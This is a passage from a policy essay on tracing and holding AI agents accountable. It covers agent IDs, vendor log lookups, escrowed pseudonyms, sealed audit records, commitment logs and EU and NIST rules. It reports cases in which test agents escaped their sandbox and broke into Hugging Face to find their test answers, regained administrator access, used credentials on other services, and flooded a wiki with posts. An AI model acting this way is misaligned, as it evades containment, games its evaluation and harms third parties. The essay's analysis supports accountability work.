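The methods described so far hide facts about an agent from the agents it deals with, and they could also hide those facts from someone the agent has harmed. For example, a flaw in the purchasing agent's model might make it request the same quote thousands of times an hour, under a new pseudonym each time, until the timber supplier's ordering system fails. The supplier would have thousands of valid proofs of good credit, but none of them would identify the agent responsible.

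*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that investigators may not know whom to investigate, and that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Serial numbers let manufacturers recall faulty products, but AI systems have no equivalent.

### What an agent ID would contain

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for every instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. One part of the ID is the same for every instance of the system and changes if the underlying model changes, and the other part is unique to the instance. The ID also links to a description of the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. If an agent starts ten sub-agents to make scam calls, the police can follow the links from any of them back to the original.

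The shared part makes a recall possible. Suppose 25 suppliers each have two complaints about purchasing agents, and 30 of the 50 complaints involve the same model. No supplier would notice a pattern in its own two complaints. If the suppliers pool them and know that the model runs a fifth of all purchasing agents, they would expect about ten of the 50 to involve it, so 30 is a clear warning. But the shared part also shows every counterparty which system it faces, and an attacker can use that.

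Chan and colleagues don't want everything made public. They recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. They also suggest that only government authorities might be able to see who the user is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and others, compares this arrangement to a car's licence plate. It defines "identity binding" as checking an identity and linking it to an agent, and stresses that the identity doesn't have to be published.

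South and colleagues ask for even less in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. They don't include the model's name in this list. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), their later work, found that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The remedy is a credential that names both the user and the agent.

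A model's name is also weak evidence of who is responsible for an agent's actions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in whose logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name doesn't reveal whether Anthropic, a customer or somebody else gave the agent its task. A protocol can handle the operator's identity, which is needed to trace an agent, separately from the model's name, which is needed to recall a flawed model.

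### What Hugging Face needed to know

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published in August show what each company knew:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
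|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Announces that it has contained an attack by an AI agent, but doesn't know which model was behind it | Has not connected the attack to its tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but sees no link |
| 20 July | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found, and reports that an OpenAI hostname appeared in its own investigation | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored |
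| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 to 29 July | | Shuts down the main model's family, including one version it had missed |

Hugging Face first needed to know how the attacker got in and which credentials it had taken. The company worked this out from its own log of more than 17,000 events, then fixed the vulnerability and replaced the credentials. It didn't need to know which model carried out the attack or who operated it.

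It then needed the operator's name, because only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. The match came four days after the announcement, and an earlier one might have prevented another intrusion at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents built on another internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to one of the company's own systems.

Other possible victims also needed to know. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was best placed to warn those services, but it could do so only after tracing the activity itself.

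Public agent cards would probably not have shortened the delay. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials has no reason to show a card, and OpenAI had never meant these agents to deal with outsiders. The companies made the connection through credentials and a hostname. The incident offers little support for publishing metadata, but it strongly suggests that victims need a quick way to ask whether an unknown agent belongs to a particular company.

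### Asking the model's vendor

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose such a way for agents that rent their model from a vendor. The victim sees what the agent does but not its account, while the vendor sees the account but not what the agent does. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can connect the two:

1. The authorised party puts an unusual code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a reply that the agent will read.
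2. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised party sends the vendor the code and the short period in which the agent read it.
4. The vendor searches its logs for that period and finds the account.

The vendor can then warn the customer or shut the agent down, and reveal the customer's name only if the law requires it. The flood of requests stops without the timber supplier ever learning who was behind it.

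Such codes worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator didn't try to evade them, but a malicious operator could rewrite incoming text to remove them. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues build the signal from features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing the signal then also removes information the agent needs.

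The method works only if the agent is still reading when somebody plants the code, and the authorised party may have to ask several vendors. It doesn't work for operators that run models on their own machines. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so the method would have worked only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

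Here the authorised party and the vendor share the power to identify an operator. A government could misuse this power to unmask a journalist whose agent is collecting public records. Chocron and colleagues require the vendor to check each request, limit the number of requests and record them for later audit. But the vendor keeps each request secret from the operator, who therefore has no chance to object.

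### Pseudonyms that a named authority can open

An agent can also carry its operator's identity in encrypted form, an option in Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 credentials. Suppose a trade registry has given the furniture maker the number 13, and a court holds the key that reveals who is behind a pseudonym. In a toy example using arithmetic modulo 23, the court's secret key is 5 and its public key is 2⁵ = 9.

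1. The agent picks a random number, 4, and sends the supplier two values, 2⁴ = 16 and 13 × 9⁴ = 9.
2. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that these values hide the number on its registry certificate. Otherwise it could encrypt a rival's number.
3. If the agent causes harm, the supplier takes the two values to the court.
4. The court computes 16⁵ = 6 and divides 9 by 6, which gives 13.

With the next supplier, the agent picks 6 and sends the pair 18 and 16. The two suppliers can't link their pairs to each other, but the court can open both.

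The court could also open pseudonyms without good reason, for example to tell a supplier which large buyer is asking for quotes. Decryption leaves no trace, so the furniture maker would never find out. Splitting the key makes this harder. If the court holds 2 and the registry holds 3, the court computes 16² = 3 and the registry computes 16³ = 2. Multiplying the results gives the 6 they need, and neither can get it alone. Each can demand a reason and keep a record of the request.

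Splitting the key helps less against a government that controls both bodies. Chan and colleagues warn that overreaching governments could force companies to reveal who uses particular systems. They add that a thief could misuse someone else's ID, so investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold identities, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation, but doesn't specify who may request an identity or under what conditions.

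A court is also too slow to stop a flood of requests. The registry could pass an urgent message to the operator without telling the supplier who the operator is. But it would need its own way to find the operator, and a registry that can always do this has the same power as the court to identify operators.

### Sealed records for an auditor

Opening a pseudonym reveals the operator's name but not the model's, so it doesn't help with recalls. To support recalls, the agent could encrypt a fuller record of each deal with an auditor's public key and give the encrypted file to the supplier. The record might contain the model, its version and the instructions the agent received. The supplier can't read the file, but if it keeps a copy, the operator can't replace the record after something goes wrong. An attestation inside the file would give the auditor some assurance that the record was originally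 accurate.

An auditor that receives all 50 complaints can spot the faulty model without telling suppliers which models the other agents use. It could then publish the faulty model's hash on a recall list, and suppliers could require each agent to prove that its model isn't on the list without revealing which model it uses.

The auditor now holds many companies' secrets, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. A corrupt employee of the auditor could also sell one furniture maker's instructions to another. Malkapuram and colleagues limit what outsiders see. In their design, a server acts as auditor and signs short statements that a chain of actions is in the log. Outsiders can check these statements without reading the full record.

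An operator that hires its own auditor can also limit what the auditor sees. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but told them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included many of the key events but not the renewed access on 19 July. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives a worse example from website privacy. TrustARC sold privacy certificates, often without checking anything, and one study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

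### Logs of commitments

The furniture maker may not want anyone else to hold its records, even sealed ones. It can keep them itself, publish only commitments to them in a hash-chained log like Gopalakrishna's, and open an entry if a regulator later asks about that order. The company can't rewrite its history once someone else has a copy of the latest hash.

Malkapuram and colleagues add consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains everything in last month's log, in the same order. The proofs are needed because a dishonest log operator could show the regulator one log and the supplier another. The regulator and supplier can detect this, but only if they compare signed roots.

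With this method, the operator controls whether the records can be opened, and the main way it can abuse that power is by refusing to open them. If the furniture maker destroys the salt, nobody can ever open the entry. But a company can also destroy salts for a legitimate reason, to erase a customer's details without breaking the log, and an investigator can't tell the two motives apart. A law could set a minimum period for keeping salts, or a contract could treat an entry that the operator can't open as evidence against the operator.

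An event that was never logged is even harder to find. Gopalakrishna notes that if verification happens outside a central gateway, a compromised verifier could check a proof, act on it and never log it. He suggests that verifiers send signed receipts to a shared log. If the furniture maker's agent also keeps a copy of each receipt, either side can expose the other's omission, but this fails if both want to hide the deal.

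### What law and official standards ask

EU law requires companies both to limit the data they use and to keep records. Only some of these rules protect an operator's secrets:

| Rule or standard | What it asks | Whose information it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5(1)(c) and 25 | Use only the personal data that a purpose requires, and apply technical measures to ensure this | People's |
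| EU digital identity wallet regulation | Build in techniques that prevent linking when a service doesn't need to identify the user | Mainly people's, although companies can also hold wallets |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The system's conduct, which can include both people's data and an operator's secrets |
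| NIST's work on agent identity | Identify agents, control what they may do and record their actions | The operator's agents; voluntary |

The wallet regulation requires member states to offer wallets by the end of 2026. It mentions zero-knowledge proofs by name, but only in a recital, which explains a law without creating a duty. Under the recital, a service should be able to check a statement about a person without seeing the data behind it. A furniture maker can't cite the recital to hide its credit line from a supplier, because the recital concerns the people who use wallets.

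The AI Act's logging duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Operators of these systems will need to check which date applies to them.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) connects these duties to audit trails that tie every action to a verified agent and a responsible person, but the duties don't cover most trading agents. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of people but not of companies. The timber supplier's agent might therefore be covered when it assesses a self-employed carpenter but not when it assesses the furniture maker. The Act also sets up a register of high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that the register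 doesn't tie a system's conduct to its entry and probably misses most agents.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 to seek comments on identity, authorisation and logging for agents. The paper is an early step towards guidance and isn't binding.

None of these rules generally requires an operator to show its logs to counterparties. The AI Act gives authorities access to logs and obliges them to protect trade secrets. An operator can therefore withhold facts from a counterparty and still disclose them to an authority. Detailed logging is harder to reconcile with the GDPR, because a log of every customer's order may hold more personal data than its purpose requires. A log of commitments reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to keep the values and salts for as long as an investigator might need them.

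### Where the two sides still disagree

Supporters of agent IDs and supporters of minimal disclosure can agree that somebody should be able to find an agent's operator, but they disagree about who should be able to notice problems. Any supplier, journalist or researcher can look for a pattern of problems if model names are public, but they must rely on an auditor to do it if only the auditor has the names.

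A second incident at OpenAI supports the case for openness. Its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, and the company stayed quiet about it for weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. However, the researchers succeeded because the agents' actions were on public record, and a published card naming the model and its tools would not have replaced that record.

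On present evidence, hiding a spending limit or a credit line from counterparties barely weakens accountability, because nobody needs either number to trace or stop an agent. Hiding the operator's identity is acceptable if somebody can reveal it quickly. Hiding which model an agent uses weakens accountability most, because fewer people can then spot a fault shared by agents using the same model. An operator that hides the model should at least give its name to a body that collects complaints.

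This assumes that such bodies would work, which nobody has shown. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than others.

Researchers could test both positions in a practice market of several hundred agents, some of them running a model with a harmless fault, such as ordering everything twice. In one version, every agent would show its operator and model, and in another, an auditor would hold that information under seal. The researchers would measure how long it took to stop a faulty agent, how long it took to notice that the faulty agents shared a model, and how often somebody accused the wrong operator. If the sealed market took hours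 longer to find the fault, the case for publishing model names would be much stronger, whereas a delay of only minutes would suggest that secrecy does little harm to accountability.

The exercise could not show whether an authority would abuse its power over real companies. Finding that out would require registries and vendors to publish how many requests to identify operators they receive, who makes them, how many they refuse and how long they take to answer. They would also have to tell operators after someone opened their records, so the operators could challenge it.
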